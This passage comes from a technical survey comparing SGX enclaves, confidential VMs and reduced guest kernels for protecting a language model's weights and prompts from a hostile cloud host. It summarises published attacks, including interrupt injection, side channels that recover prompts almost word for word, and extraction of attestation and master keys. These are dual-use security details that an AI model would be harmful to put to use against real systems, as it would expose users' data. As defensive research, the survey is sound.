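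The same choice explains its speed. Schambach and colleagues served Llama 3.1 8B, a model slightly larger than the company's, on an Nvidia H200 GPU and found no measurable slowdown compared with a plain CVM using the same confidential GPU. Both had a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% compared with an unprotected system. Checking the program added about 15 milliseconds to the 1.16 seconds needed to attest the CVM and GPU, though the test program did nothing but exit.

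| | Veil | NestedSGX | EnclaveX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted software in the guest | Monitor and services, about 4,100 lines, and the enclave | SVSM with about 5,500 added lines, and the enclave | Whole guest kernel, attestation module, SCONE and the program |
| How the protected program starts | Hypervisor switches to VMPL2 | Driver requests a switch to VMPL0 | As an ordinary process; keys arrive after attestation |
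| Changes to the host | About 400 lines added to KVM | None beyond AMD's support for VMPLs | None described |
| Changes to the guest kernel | About 560 lines added, plus a 700-line module | An 800-line driver | Attestation module; memory dumps disabled |
| Changes to programs | About 200 lines each, and a static build | Few or none if they use the SGX development kit or the Occlum library operating system | None to source code; needs a policy |
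| Stops a root user in the guest | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every route to the program's memory is closed |
| Stops a compromised guest kernel | Yes | Yes | No |

### Replacing Linux with a smaller kernel

If the company controls the whole guest, it can also reduce what is in it. Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Gramine-TDX*, replaced Linux in an Intel CVM with a version of Gramine, a library operating system first used with SGX. They compared its size with three builds of Linux:

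| Guest kernel | Binary size | Lines of code compiled in | Places that read data from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.19, standard Ubuntu build | 68 MB | 2,048,000 | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19, configured for TDX | 56 MB | 2,046,000 | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1, configured for small virtual machines | 27 MB | 1,067,000 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 1.2 MB | 57,000 | 177 |

The last column comes from an automated tool that can miss some places and wrongly count others, but the differences are large. Trimming Linux helps, but the smallest Linux build still has about 19 times as much code as Gramine-TDX.

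Gramine-TDX omits much of this code by leaving the file system and network software on the host. It encrypts the files that the user marks as sensitive before the host stores them, but programs must encrypt their own network traffic. A configuration file called a manifest lists the hashes of the program and its libraries. TDX's registers record the firmware, the kernel and the manifest, so checking those three values also verifies the program and its libraries.

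A Gramine-TDX guest runs a single program and can't create a second process, so the contractor couldn't open a shell. By default, the guest also ignores command-line arguments and environment variables from the host, which could otherwise be used to turn on detailed logging. Altering the manifest would change the measurement. But Kuvaiskii and colleagues exclude attacks on the program itself. If a malicious prompt exploited a flaw in PyTorch, the attacker would have the weights even with a small kernel.

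The program needs no changes. Kuvaiskii and colleagues ran 11 unmodified workloads, including image classification in PyTorch and a compressed LLaMA model. The machine-learning workloads averaged less than 10% overhead compared with running directly on the server. With more threads, overhead rose to as much as 24% for PyTorch and 87% for LLaMA, though Linux in a TDX guest was no faster on LLaMA.

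Input and output were much slower. File copying ran at 5% to 6% of normal speed, and a web server sending 10 KB pages reached 6% to 7% of its normal throughput. A model server would slow down less because it sends little text for each second of computation, but reading 14 GB of weights at start-up could take a long time. The company also couldn't use a GPU, which Gramine-TDX doesn't support, or any serving software that starts several processes.

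Asterinas aims to replace Linux for a much wider range of programs. *Asterinas* (2025) describes a kernel with more than 100,000 lines of Rust. Its schedulers, file system and network sockets are written in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out most memory errors, and sit on a separate base layer called OSTD. The kernel described in the paper supported over 210 Linux system calls, and the project's documentation now lists more than 230. The paper compares the kernel's speed with that of Linux only on a single processor core and leaves multi-core tests for later.

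Safe Rust should make it harder for an outsider to take over the kernel. It protects much less against the contractor, because a kernel that runs ordinary Linux programs can also run a shell. In June 2026, Asterinas (2026) released a version with `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to read another program's memory. Developers need it, but a malicious administrator could use it too. The company would have to remove shell access and debugging tools itself, as it would on Linux.

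### Objections and replies

One objection to nested enclaves is that they add trusted code to the part of the guest where a flaw does the most damage. Ahmad and colleagues reply that 4,100 lines are few enough to test thoroughly, rewrite in a safer language or formally verify. This is reasonable, since Zhou and colleagues have verified a comparable module in VeriSMo, but nobody has reported doing the same for Veil or NestedSGX. Running a large program in the enclave also adds more trusted code, such as a library operating system.

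Slow switches are a further cost. Ahmad and colleagues answer that the total depends on how often the program switches. If it switches $N$ times a second and each switch takes $C$ cycles, the cost per second is

$$N \cdot C$$

If the model server made 1,000 system calls a second from a Veil enclave, with two switches per call, the switches would use about 14 million cycles a second, or 0.5% of a 3 GHz core. The busiest of Veil's five test programs left its enclave about 35,500 times a second. By the same calculation, its switches would use 17% of such a core, not counting the time spent copying data. Handling system calls in batches would reduce the number of switches, but Ahmad and colleagues left this for future work.

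Nested enclaves also bring back some of the porting work that CVMs were supposed to remove. Ahmad and colleagues consider 200 lines per program minor because many of their test programs have tens of thousands. But those programs were much simpler than PyTorch, and the Veil prototype supports only one thread per enclave and 96 system calls. They suggest adding a library operating system to run more software. NestedSGX already supports one, Occlum, as well as threads, but it can't yet move enclave memory to disk or let an enclave share memory freely with the rest of its program. *The Road to Trust* argues that none of NestedSGX's limitations is inherent in the design.

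EnclaveX is at an early stage too. Schambach and colleagues tested it only with TDX, on a pre-production server, and had to skip part of the check on Intel's signature and some of the GPU's measurements. They claim it also works with AMD and Arm, which is plausible because it needs only a CVM and a kernel module, but they give no results for either.

### Whether anyone uses these systems

None of the five appears to be in production. Veil, NestedSGX and Gramine-TDX are research prototypes. The Asterinas project made production readiness in ordinary and confidential virtual machines its priority for 2026. It described its June release as a major step towards running as the guest for Confidential Containers, a project that runs Kubernetes workloads in CVMs.

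Most of these designs also need support from the cloud provider. Veil requires a modified hypervisor. NestedSGX needs a host that can switch a guest between VMPLs, which standard KVM can't yet do. It also needs VMPL0 for its own monitor, but Azure's paravisor already occupies that level. Gramine-TDX needs two helper programs on the host, and because a TDX guest can't start another TDX guest inside itself, a customer has to rent an entire physical server. Kuvaiskii and colleagues are looking at letting a rented virtual machine start a second one beside it, as Amazon's Nitro Enclaves allows. Asterinas and EnclaveX are probably easier to adopt, since each mainly changes software that the customer installs in the guest.

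## Does less trusted code make a safer system?

Veil, NestedSGX and Gramine-TDX are all designed to reduce the amount of code that can read a customer's secrets. The idea is older than confidential computing. The US Department of Defense defined the trusted computing base in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, and tied it to a formally verifiable security policy, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). If the trusted base was small, people could hope to check it completely.

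The usual argument today is statistical. Kuvaiskii and colleagues write that the size of the TCB correlates closely with the number of potential vulnerabilities. A simple model makes the reasoning explicit:

$$N = H + \sum_i L_i \, d_i \, r_i$$

$N$ is the expected number of faults an attacker could use. $L_i$ is the number of lines in component $i$, $d_i$ is the number of faults per line, and $r_i$ is the share of those faults the attacker can reach and exploit. $H$ stands for faults in the processor. Removing code lowers $N$ if the remaining code is no worse than before, but it can't bring $N$ below $H$.

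An attacker needs only one fault. If faults occur independently and $N$ is the expected number of them, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-N}$. Suppose, for illustration, that $N$ is 10. Halving it to 5 lowers that chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%, while reducing it to 0.1 lowers the chance to about 10%. A modest cut may therefore do little against a patient attacker, while a very large one may do a lot.

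### Counting the code around the model

Published line counts differ mainly because they cover different code. The 25 million lines often given for Linux cover the whole source tree. Misono and colleagues built Linux 6.8 with the default settings for a KVM guest and counted only the files that the build used, which came to 2.3 million lines. They also counted the guest's firmware (206,000 lines on AMD and 764,000 on Intel) and the platform firmware that the two companies publish (29,000 lines for AMD and 45,000 for Intel).

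OpenNN's *Source lines of code* gives 834,319 lines of C and C++ for PyTorch 2.12, or 920,576 with GPU code, excluding Python code, tests and third-party libraries. OpenNN is a competing library, but it explains its method, and the number is plausible. An undated count of the whole repository, *pytorch / pytorch*, gives 1.19 million lines without tests, 18% of them Python.

A developer who divides the program by hand can put far less code in an enclave. *Privado* (2018) started from about 30,000 lines of mathematical and neural-network libraries from Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, and kept only what each of ten models needed, which removed 34.7% on average. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) needed only 1,300 trusted lines, because its hardware only helps prepare a cryptographic protocol between two servers. The paper counts 38,000 lines for another system, TF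 Trusted, but this is an undercount because it includes only header files. These systems are at best a rough guide for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

The table combines these counts for the language-model company's server, in thousands of lines:

| Setting | Machine-learning code | Operating system layer | Guest and platform firmware | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-partitioned enclave | 1.3–38 | Not counted separately | Not counted | 1.3–38 |
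| PyTorch in an enclave with Gramine | 834 | 40 | Not counted | 874 |
| PyTorch in a TDX guest with Gramine-TDX | 834 | 57 | 45 (TDX module only) | 936 |
| PyTorch in an SEV-SNP guest with Linux | 834 | 2,307 | 235 | 3,376 |
| PyTorch in a TDX guest with Linux | 834 | 2,304 | 809 | 3,947 |

Without PyTorch, the Linux guests have 64 to 78 times as much counted code as Gramine's library operating system. With PyTorch included, they have only about four times as much as the enclave. The reduced guest has 7% more than the enclave, but the counts are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. These are realistic ways to run a model, since *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in both SGX and TDX.

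The three settings with Gramine or a hand-partitioned enclave look smaller partly because the totals leave out some of their firmware. SGX also relies on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, which Intel doesn't publish. *CCX* (2026) gives some idea of its size, since it recreates SGX's microprograms in 4,462 lines of Arm firmware, but that code sits on top of about 593,000 lines of existing firmware.

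Every PyTorch setting also needs a Python interpreter and mathematical libraries. Counting them would narrow the gap further, though counting the other programs in an ordinary Linux guest would widen it. *SEED* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2026) puts the trusted software in a typical confidential VM at 690 MB. Its own SEV-SNP guest needs 22 MB and can run PyTorch containers, but that figure excludes PyTorch itself, which is supplied separately. The design removes most of the usual container software and builds the rest into the kernel.

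Jarkas and colleagues say that 22 MB of trusted code is small enough to audit line by line. This seems optimistic, because the 22 MB includes a Linux kernel, and a 27 MB kernel that Kuvaiskii and colleagues measured had more than a million lines. Size in megabytes is also a poor guide to the number of lines. Misono and colleagues' Linux kernel was 13 MB and Kuvaiskii and colleagues' TDX kernel was 56 MB, but both had between 2 and 2.3 million lines.

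### Some lines matter more than others

The company's users send prompts to PyTorch in all of these settings, so neither kind of boundary stops a malicious prompt that exploits a fault in PyTorch. It is hard to tell how often this could happen. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 machine-learning containers and found that unneeded software made up as much as 80% of some containers and increased known vulnerabilities by up to 99%. Very few of the reported vulnerabilities were in the machine-learning packages themselves. This could mean that the packages are secure or that few people have looked for vulnerabilities in them, and the paper calls for more scrutiny. The company can remove unneeded packages under either design.

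Line counts also don't show how much of a kernel an attacker can reach. Kuvaiskii and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of Gramine-TDX's 57,000 lines are potentially vulnerable and need hardening. They could not produce a similar estimate for Linux, because it would have meant tracing every path from hundreds of inputs.

Removing features sometimes removes a real fault. The Heckler attack could give a malicious host control of a Linux guest through an old feature kept for compatibility. Gramine-TDX ignores that feature, so it was never vulnerable, while Linux's developers had to write a patch.

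The programming language matters too. *safeL4* (2026) describes a microkernel with 11,688 lines of Rust, of which 1,765 are "unsafe" code that the compiler can't fully check for memory errors. A reviewer would sensibly start with those 1,765 lines. The paper also warns that neither source size nor the size of the linked program fully represents what a user has to trust.

### What the reported vulnerabilities show

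Misono and colleagues also searched the MITRE database of publicly reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) for the words "SEV", "SNP" and "TDX". They found 58 up to June 2024, 49 of them in AMD's technologies, which had been on the market longer, and 9 in Intel's.

| Attack | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Host attacks guest | 47 | 81% |
| Host software attacks the host | 5 | 9% |
| Guest attacks another guest | 3 | 5% |
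| Guest attacks host | 3 | 5% |

They attribute 54% of the CVEs to platform firmware and 39% to improper validation, where code failed to check its input properly. For SEV-SNP, 17 of the 18 software flaws that let a host attack a guest were in the firmware, and the other was in a kernel.

AMD's firmware had more than a thousand times as many of these flaws per line as Linux, but the search terms make that comparison unfair. An ordinary Linux flaw that lets someone take over a server through the network can endanger a CVM just as much, and there would be no reason for its description to mention SEV. The study is good evidence that a small component can have many serious flaws when it takes requests from a hostile host, but weak evidence about how much danger the guest kernel adds.

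A single mistake in that firmware can also matter more than many mistakes elsewhere. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, describes one that Google's researchers found in AMD's firmware. The mistake, which AMD has fixed, could have left a guest without any of SEV-SNP's protections under the right conditions.

Intel's more recent figures allow a fairer comparison because they cover SGX and TDX on the same chips. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists 24 groups of flaws that Intel disclosed between February 2024 and February 2026. Eleven of them affected fifth-generation Xeon processors, which support both technologies. For seven of the eleven, the fix was a new version of the TDX module, which SGX enclaves don't use. The other four needed new microcode or firmware.

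The additional software layer brought additional flaws, which supports the case for trusting less code. But TDX wasn't necessarily nearly three times as dangerous. The list doesn't weigh the flaws by severity, and researchers may have examined TDX more closely because it is newer.

### Faults that a shorter program can't avoid

In August 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed two high-severity flaws in its Xeon 6 processors, each affecting both SGX and TDX. Either flaw could let someone who already had privileged access to the machine gain more. Intel employees found the flaws, and the company released microcode to fix them. Until a server had that update, making the customer's program smaller did not protect it from either flaw.

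SGX has a long history of such problems. In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022) compared nine groups of processor flaws across eight generations of Intel chips from 2015 to 2021. Skylake, the oldest, had eight of the nine. Rocket Lake, one of the two newest, had two, and no generation had fewer. Some of the flaws could expose any data in an enclave, and the enclave's developer could not prevent it.

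Enclaves that Intel itself wrote and signed were vulnerable too. *SGAxe* reports that researchers used a processor leak to obtain a secret attestation key from them. The key let the researchers pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Intel's enclaves are small programs written by specialists, so this is strong evidence against treating a short program as safe.

It is much weaker evidence against preferring a short program to a long one. In the model above, processor flaws add to $H$, which is the same for both programs on a given chip. $H$ may account for most of the key server's risk, but running it in a full Linux guest would add the risk from faults in the kernel, and those would remain even after Intel fixed the processor.

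### How long the flaws stay open

The number of flaws matters less if fixes arrive quickly. Because SGX doesn't trust the operating system, Intel distributes many of its fixes through motherboard makers, in firmware updates. Van Schaik and colleagues collected these updates from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six SGX vulnerabilities. The median manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to cover half its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. By contrast, an earlier study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

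The 52 days cover only the time until a fix became available. Owners still had to install it, usually by hand. A company that relies on SGX therefore has to choose between turning away customers with outdated machines and trusting hardware with known flaws.

Van Schaik and colleagues studied two products that faced this choice. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' transactions private. They extracted its master key from a server with a flaw that had been public for two months. Intel's attestation service had still rated such machines as fully trusted during that time. The network had used the same key since its launch in 2020, so it opened the private records of every contract on the network. Replacing the key could protect future transactions but not old ones.

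PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, accepted machines even when attestation reported them as out of date. Researchers extracted keys that decrypt the discs. Halving the enclave's code would not have changed the result in either case.

A cloud provider can update its servers more consistently than PowerDVD's customers update their home computers, so the 52-day figure may not apply to the language-model company. But the company doesn't trust the provider, so its key server has to check that the updates are installed. By default, a verifier receives Intel's new reference data for this check 12 months after a flaw becomes public, though it can request the data earlier. Until February 10, 2027, a key server with default settings could therefore send the model's key to a machine that still has the TDX flaws Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026.

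If the hypervisor supports it, the operator can replace the TDX module while the machine is running, which partly offsets TDX's larger amount of trusted code. The Xeon 6 flaws required a firmware update from the server's manufacturer. Some SGX fixes can also be loaded without a firmware update, but then every enclave has to be restarted.

### What a hash of a whole operating system is worth

The company's engineers can read all the code behind the key server's hash, but no one has read all the code in a Linux guest with PyTorch. Changing one library changes the hash unpredictably, so no one can tell from the hash alone whether the change is a security fix or a backdoor. On a public cloud, the image may also include a paravisor that the customer didn't choose.

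The company can at least build its own image and know what went into it. A user who sends the company a medical question can't do that, so they would need a reproducible build to check the image.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often this is possible in 115 projects that use SGX, SEV-SNP or TDX. Only 27 provided both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers could reproduce the measurement for ten of those, three of them only with information from the developers. For the other 91% of the 115 projects, an outsider could not connect the measurement to any source code.

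There was no sign that smaller enclaves were more likely to be reproducible. Among the non-academic projects, 6 of 65 for SGX were reproducible, compared with 4 of 14 for SEV-SNP and none of 3 for TDX. The differences were not statistically significant ($p = 0.099$), and the samples for SEV-SNP and TDX were small. The choice of build tools mattered more. Of the projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds, 42.9% were reproducible, compared with 5.3% of those with no identifiable build system.

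Some of the failures had simple causes. SGX versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database created a new certificate during each build and included it in the measured code, so no two builds could match. Secret Network's SGX software was not reproducible by design, but its newer SEV-SNP version was. In its TDX version, the initial measurement and one of the four additional registers matched, but the other three registers did not.

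Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, ten of whom said they did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility. Someone has to publish the code, control the build and review the result, whatever the size of the program. A verifier can learn more from a well-managed Linux image than from a short enclave whose source code is secret.

### What evidence would settle the question

The best test would run the same program in an enclave, a reduced guest and a standard Linux guest on the same hardware. Researchers would then collect every vulnerability published over several years in each component, including ordinary Linux and PyTorch flaws whose reports never mention confidential computing. For each one, they would check whether it exposed the program's secrets to the host or to someone on the network, and how many days passed before the machine had a fix.

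The test would need at least two programs, because the benefit of an enclave should depend on the program. Judging by the line counts, the key server should have far fewer exploitable faults in an enclave than in a Linux guest, but the difference should be much smaller for PyTorch. If both programs were exposed for about the same number of days in every setting, because processor and firmware flaws outweighed everything else, the size of the customer's software would hardly matter.

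Even this would count only the flaws that researchers had found and published. Records of real break-ins would be better evidence, since they would show which flaws attackers use. Cloud providers are best placed to collect them, but they have little reason to publicize their own break-ins and can't see much of what happens inside a customer's protected memory.

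## Which boundary is easier to defend against the host?

The language-model company's key server needs a network connection from its host, and the model server also needs a disk and interrupts. Hardware prevents the host from reading protected memory but doesn't check the data the host sends in, so software inside the boundary has to check it. The checks differ between an enclave and a CVM because they rely on the host for different things.

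### False replies from the kernel

*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a hostile kernel can take control of a program by giving false replies to its system calls. Checkoway and Shacham altered a Linux kernel so that it worked normally except for the numbers it returned from a few memory-management calls. This was enough to take control of programs that use C's standard memory allocator.

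Another example was the Apache web server, which ran several copies of itself that started from the same pool of random data. Each copy mixed in its process ID and the time to make its random numbers different. A kernel that gave two copies the same ID and time could make their numbers match. An attacker could then replay a recorded encrypted session, such as one that made a payment.

Checkoway and Shacham argue that the system-call interface is hard to secure partly because programs use the kernel's replies for purposes that have little to do with their official meaning. A program may rely on a process ID for security, for example, though few programmers would think of it as a security feature. The interface also wasn't designed for a hostile kernel, and calls come from every layer of a program, including libraries its developer may never have read. Checking a reply can be nearly as much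 work as producing it. To check memory allocation, for instance, the protected side may need to keep its own full record of memory.

These experiments ran on ordinary Linux, without enclave hardware. They therefore show what false replies can do to an unprepared program, but an enclave can include software that checks the replies first.

### The 2019 review of enclave runtimes

The enclave's runtime, which handles entry and exit and copies data across the boundary, does that checking. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the source code of eight runtimes, six of them for SGX, including those from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found at least one vulnerability in every runtime and 35 in total, five of which received CVE numbers.

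"A Tale of Two Worlds" sorts the flaws it found in enclave runtimes into ten classes. Three concern the processor's state when a program enters or leaves the enclave. For example, Intel's runtime didn't reset a processor flag that controls the direction in which some instructions move through memory, so untrusted code could set the flag before entry and make the enclave corrupt its own data. The entry code can prevent this by clearing the flag.

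The other seven classes concern the data itself, including pointers, text strings and replies from outside. An SGX enclave often receives data as a pointer to a buffer in ordinary memory. If the pointer instead refers to memory inside the enclave, the enclave may reveal or overwrite its own secrets. The runtime therefore has to check that the whole buffer is outside the enclave, and several runtimes omitted this check in places.

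Even a correct check can come too late. Intel's tool measured the length of an incoming string before checking its address. It rejected bad pointers afterwards, but the measuring had already leaked information about the enclave's memory. Intel changed the design so that untrusted code supplies the length. The enclave doesn't trust that length, so it checks the address range, copies the data and adds its own end marker.

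Memory-safe languages didn't fully solve the problem, since the review also found a weakness in a runtime written in Rust. In a 2020 follow-up talk, *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder raised the totals to more than 40 vulnerabilities, 11 classes and seven CVEs. Developers have fixed many of these flaws, so the totals are better evidence of how easy such mistakes are to make than of how safe current runtimes are.

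Researchers have also tried to find or rule out such flaws automatically. *Detect Iago Vulnerabilities in Legacy Code with Reverse Syscall Fuzzing* (Cui, 2020) presents a tool that gives programs bad system-call replies and looks for places where they wrongly trust them. *BesFS* (Shinde, 2018) proves that a narrower interface, covering only files, is safe against a malicious operating system. The proof, which contains 118 lemmas and two main theorems, is much stronger evidence than a code review, but it covers only one of the services that a program like PyTorch needs.

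### What a CVM takes from the host

A CVM's own kernel answers its programs' system calls, but the host still supplies the virtual hardware underneath:

| Service | SGX enclave | CVM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for programs | Untrusted kernel offers addresses and pages; runtime checks them | Guest kernel allocates it from pages it has accepted from the host |
| Files | Untrusted kernel answers file requests | Guest kernel runs the file system on a virtual disk from the host |
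| Process IDs and threads | Untrusted kernel | Guest kernel |
| Interrupts | Processor leaves the enclave, and the outside kernel handles them | Handlers run inside the guest kernel |
| Description of the hardware | Untrusted software supplies much of it | Trusted components supply part, the host the rest |

When Linux's developers wrote most of the code that reads this virtual hardware, they assumed they could trust hardware. Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish two ways for a host to abuse that trust. It can send malformed input, which breaks the rules of an interface, such as a length that runs past the end of a buffer. A bounds check catches this. The host can also send malicious input, which follows the rules but has a harmful value, so a bounds check doesn't catch it. For example, a false time can make an expired certificate look valid.

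For the second kind, the guest needs a source of information that the host doesn't control. Kleen and Reshetova give randomness as an example in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*. Linux normally gathers randomness from the timing of interrupts, which the host controls. A TDX guest now starts only if it can also mix in 256 bits from the processor's random number instructions. For time, the guest can rely on a processor counter that always moves forward, but it needs a trusted server on the network to get the actual date.

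Processor-feature queries had a similar weakness. The TDX module answers most of them, but the guest kernel passed the rest to the host, and a false answer could enable code that nobody had checked. The kernel now passes on only queries in a range reserved for software and returns zero for the others.

### Hardening a Linux guest

Device drivers account for more than 95% of the Linux code that uses these interfaces. In Linux 5.15, drivers' start-up routines alone contained 5,198 places that could read data from the host. *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, by Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues, describes three ways to deal with them: removing what the guest doesn't need, reviewing what remains, and testing it with bad input.

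Removing drivers does the most to defend a confidential virtual machine against its host. Intel's filter blocks drivers for the PCI bus, the usual connection for devices, except for four from virtio, a standard family of virtual devices. These four provide networking, a disk, a console and file sharing. The filter can't stop other drivers' start-up routines from running, so further filters limit the hardware addresses those routines can read.

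ACPI tables, the firmware tables that describe a machine to its operating system, need a filter too. There are more than 55 kinds, and some contain small programs that the kernel runs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* mentions an attack in which a malicious host used such a program to run its own code in the guest kernel. The attack worked because the boot attestation didn't cover the tables. Intel's design measures them and allows only six kinds by default. Measurement alone isn't enough, because the person checking a hash is unlikely to understand what the programs in the tables can do. One of the allowed tables is large and complex, and Kleen and Reshetova leave hardening the code that interprets it for later.

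After removal, Reshetova and colleagues still expected well over 1,500 places where the kernel could read host data. A program traces host data through the source code, and a reviewer marks each use as safe or a concern. Typical concerns are values that determine a memory address or how many times a loop runs. The tracing program misses much of the data that arrives through memory shared with devices, so testers also feed the kernel bad input and look for failures.

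This work reduces the risk, but Reshetova and colleagues don't claim that it makes a guest secure. It also doesn't cover ordinary programs in the guest that trust data from the host. In a 2023 discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, Daniel Berrangé gave the example of start-up tools that accept login keys from the host, which would let a malicious host supply its own key and log in. Such a tool has to get its settings from a source the guest can verify, such as the company's attestation server.

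### Interrupts

Interrupts are riskier for a CVM than for an enclave. The untrusted kernel handles an enclave's interrupts outside the enclave, but a CVM's handlers run inside the guest with the guest kernel's full privileges. The host can therefore make trusted code run whenever it chooses.

TDX blocks the host from directly injecting interrupt numbers 0 to 30, which cover nearly all the processor's own error signals. Otherwise, the host could falsely report a program error to the guest kernel. But the host could still inject other numbers. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) used interrupts whose handlers change a program's registers to bypass login checks on both TDX and SEV-SNP guests.

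The general remedy is for trusted software, such as an SVSM or a paravisor, to accept only the interrupts the guest expects. The host can still delay an interrupt or drop a signal between two of the guest's virtual processors, and the kernel has to stop safely if that happens.

### What the host can observe

A host that sends only correct data can still learn from the order in which a program uses memory. The untrusted operating system controls an enclave's page tables, so it can make a page temporarily unavailable and see when the enclave next needs it. It also knows the page's address within the program. Van Bulck and colleagues attribute this leak to the hardware design and consider it unavoidable in software.

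A CVM's guest kernel keeps its page tables in private memory, so the host can't see which program is using a page or for what. But the hypervisor can make a page unavailable in the outer layer of tables. Even the TDX module allows this, because hypervisors need to do it for ordinary memory management. The host can therefore still see which 4 KB pages the guest accesses.

The host must first work out what each page contains. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) did this on TDX by combining page accesses with the timing of the guest's requests for new memory and the parts of its disk it read, both of which the host can see. The guest's private page tables made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. The host can also observe a guest in great detail. Bertani and colleagues report that researchers interrupted AMD's encrypted virtual machines after every instruction, using a technique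 first developed for SGX enclaves.

### What this means for a language model

Let $A(x)$ be the sequence of memory locations that a program uses when it processes a prompt $x$. To reveal nothing except the prompt's length, the program needs

$$|x| = |x'| \implies A(x) \approx A(x')$$

where $\approx$ means that an observer can't tell the two sequences apart. Most of the arithmetic in an ordinary language model comes close to this, because the model multiplies by the same weights whatever the prompt contains. Some optimizations don't. The system that Jo and colleagues attacked saves time by skipping weights that a given word doesn't need. By observing which weights it used, they recovered prompts and responses almost word for word, while slowing the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

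The attack requires a copy of the base model's weights. An operator who doesn't have the company's weights couldn't use it directly, but a company that had adapted a public model would be at risk. The company can avoid this leak by not skipping weights, though the model would run somewhat slower.

Keeping the weights secret helps less with the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered pieces by looking them up in tables. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that used these lookups to reconstruct prompts in an unmodified TDX guest with over 90% similarity to the original text. A confidential GPU hides its own memory accesses from the host, but the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. *I Know What You Said* (2025) found a similar leak in the next step, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each piece of text. This step can also run on the CPU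 while a GPU does the main computation.

Programs can hide their lookups by storing a table in a secret random order and reshuffling it regularly. A standard method slowed the tokenizer by a factor of 19.3. Lee and colleagues made this practical by relying on the fact that a tokenizer's tables never change. Their system keeps several shuffled copies, so one can serve requests while another is reshuffled, and it processes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU works on the previous one. For three of the four models they tested, the first word of the response arrived as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer.

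An enclave would need the same protection, because its host can watch page accesses more easily. Other parts of a language model may also leak. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that researchers haven't systematically studied several of them in protected environments, including the cache of intermediate results.

### A narrow interface or a wide one

Checkoway and Shacham concluded that software that runs on an untrusted kernel should be designed to do so. The key server fits this advice well because it could accept one fixed-size request and return one fixed-size reply, with hardly any pointers or system calls to check. The enclave is easier to defend here, provided the company keeps the enclave's runtime up to date.

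PyTorch is different because it needs files, threads and large amounts of memory. An enclave can supply these through a library operating system, but this exposes it again to much of the wide system-call interface. In a CVM, most of those requests stay inside the guest, and mainly disk blocks and network packets cross the boundary. The guest can encrypt both and detect changes, although common Linux disk protection doesn't detect when the host replaces the whole disk with an old copy. Checking I/O through a few virtual devices seems easier than checking every reply PyTorch might need from a hostile kernel.

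That boundary is hard to keep secure in Linux while many people change the code. In *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, Reshetova (2023) asked kernel developers how to review Intel's work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, called distrust of the hypervisor "a very funny threat model". He argued that hardening was just fixing bugs so that Linux could handle broken hardware, which its developers had done for years. David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat replied that only a few drivers need to be safe in a CVM.

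Kroah-Hartman is right that many of the fixes are ordinary bug fixes that can benefit every Linux user. But a hostile host can deliberately return the most damaging value, which broken hardware doesn't usually produce. A maintainer who tests only for broken devices may therefore miss a false time or a well-timed interrupt. In 2023, Intel still kept some of its hardening patches outside the main kernel, so the company running the workload should check which protections its own kernel includes.

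The 2019 review covered enclave runtimes and Intel's audit covered Linux guests, so their counts can't show which boundary is easier to defend. A fair comparison would run PyTorch in a current enclave runtime and in a hardened Linux guest, and give reviewers the same time and testing tools for each. They would count the flaws that let the host reach the weights or prompts, then repeat the test over several releases. If new Linux versions kept introducing such flaws while the enclave runtime improved, the enclave's narrower interface would be the better choice even for PyTorch.

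## How much work it takes to run existing machine-learning software

The language-model company's working service consists of a Python serving script, PyTorch, the compiled libraries PyTorch loads, and 14 GB of weights on a disk. The company can move this service into an enclave, using either Intel's development kit or a library operating system, or into a CVM. The service must then run and also keep the weights and prompts from the operator. A port can run correctly and still expose the weights, and the model's answers would not show this.

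### Splitting the program by hand

Intel's SGX software development kit (SDK) is for C and C++ programmers who want to divide a program into a trusted part, which runs in the enclave, and an untrusted part, which runs outside. The company would have to do the following:

1. **Choose what goes inside.** The weights, the prompts and everything PyTorch computes from them have to stay in the enclave, so nearly all the inference code does too. The code that decrypts users' connections also belongs inside, since the untrusted part would otherwise see the prompts. Accepting connections and fetching encrypted files can stay outside.
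2. **Declare the calls.** A definition file lists every function that each part may call in the other, and a tool in the SDK generates the code that copies the data across.
3. **Replace what won't run.** SGX forbids some instructions inside an enclave, including those that make system calls and the `CPUID` instruction. PyTorch's libraries need system calls for files and threads, and they use `CPUID` to choose the fastest routines for the processor. The company has to substitute the SDK's own versions or pass each request outside. It also has to rewrite the serving script in C++ or port a Python interpreter.
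4. **Add attestation.** The company writes the code that requests a quote, receives the key and decrypts the weights.

The definition file for a server that takes one encrypted request at a time might contain:

```
trusted {
    public int answer([in, size=n] const uint8_t* request, size_t n,
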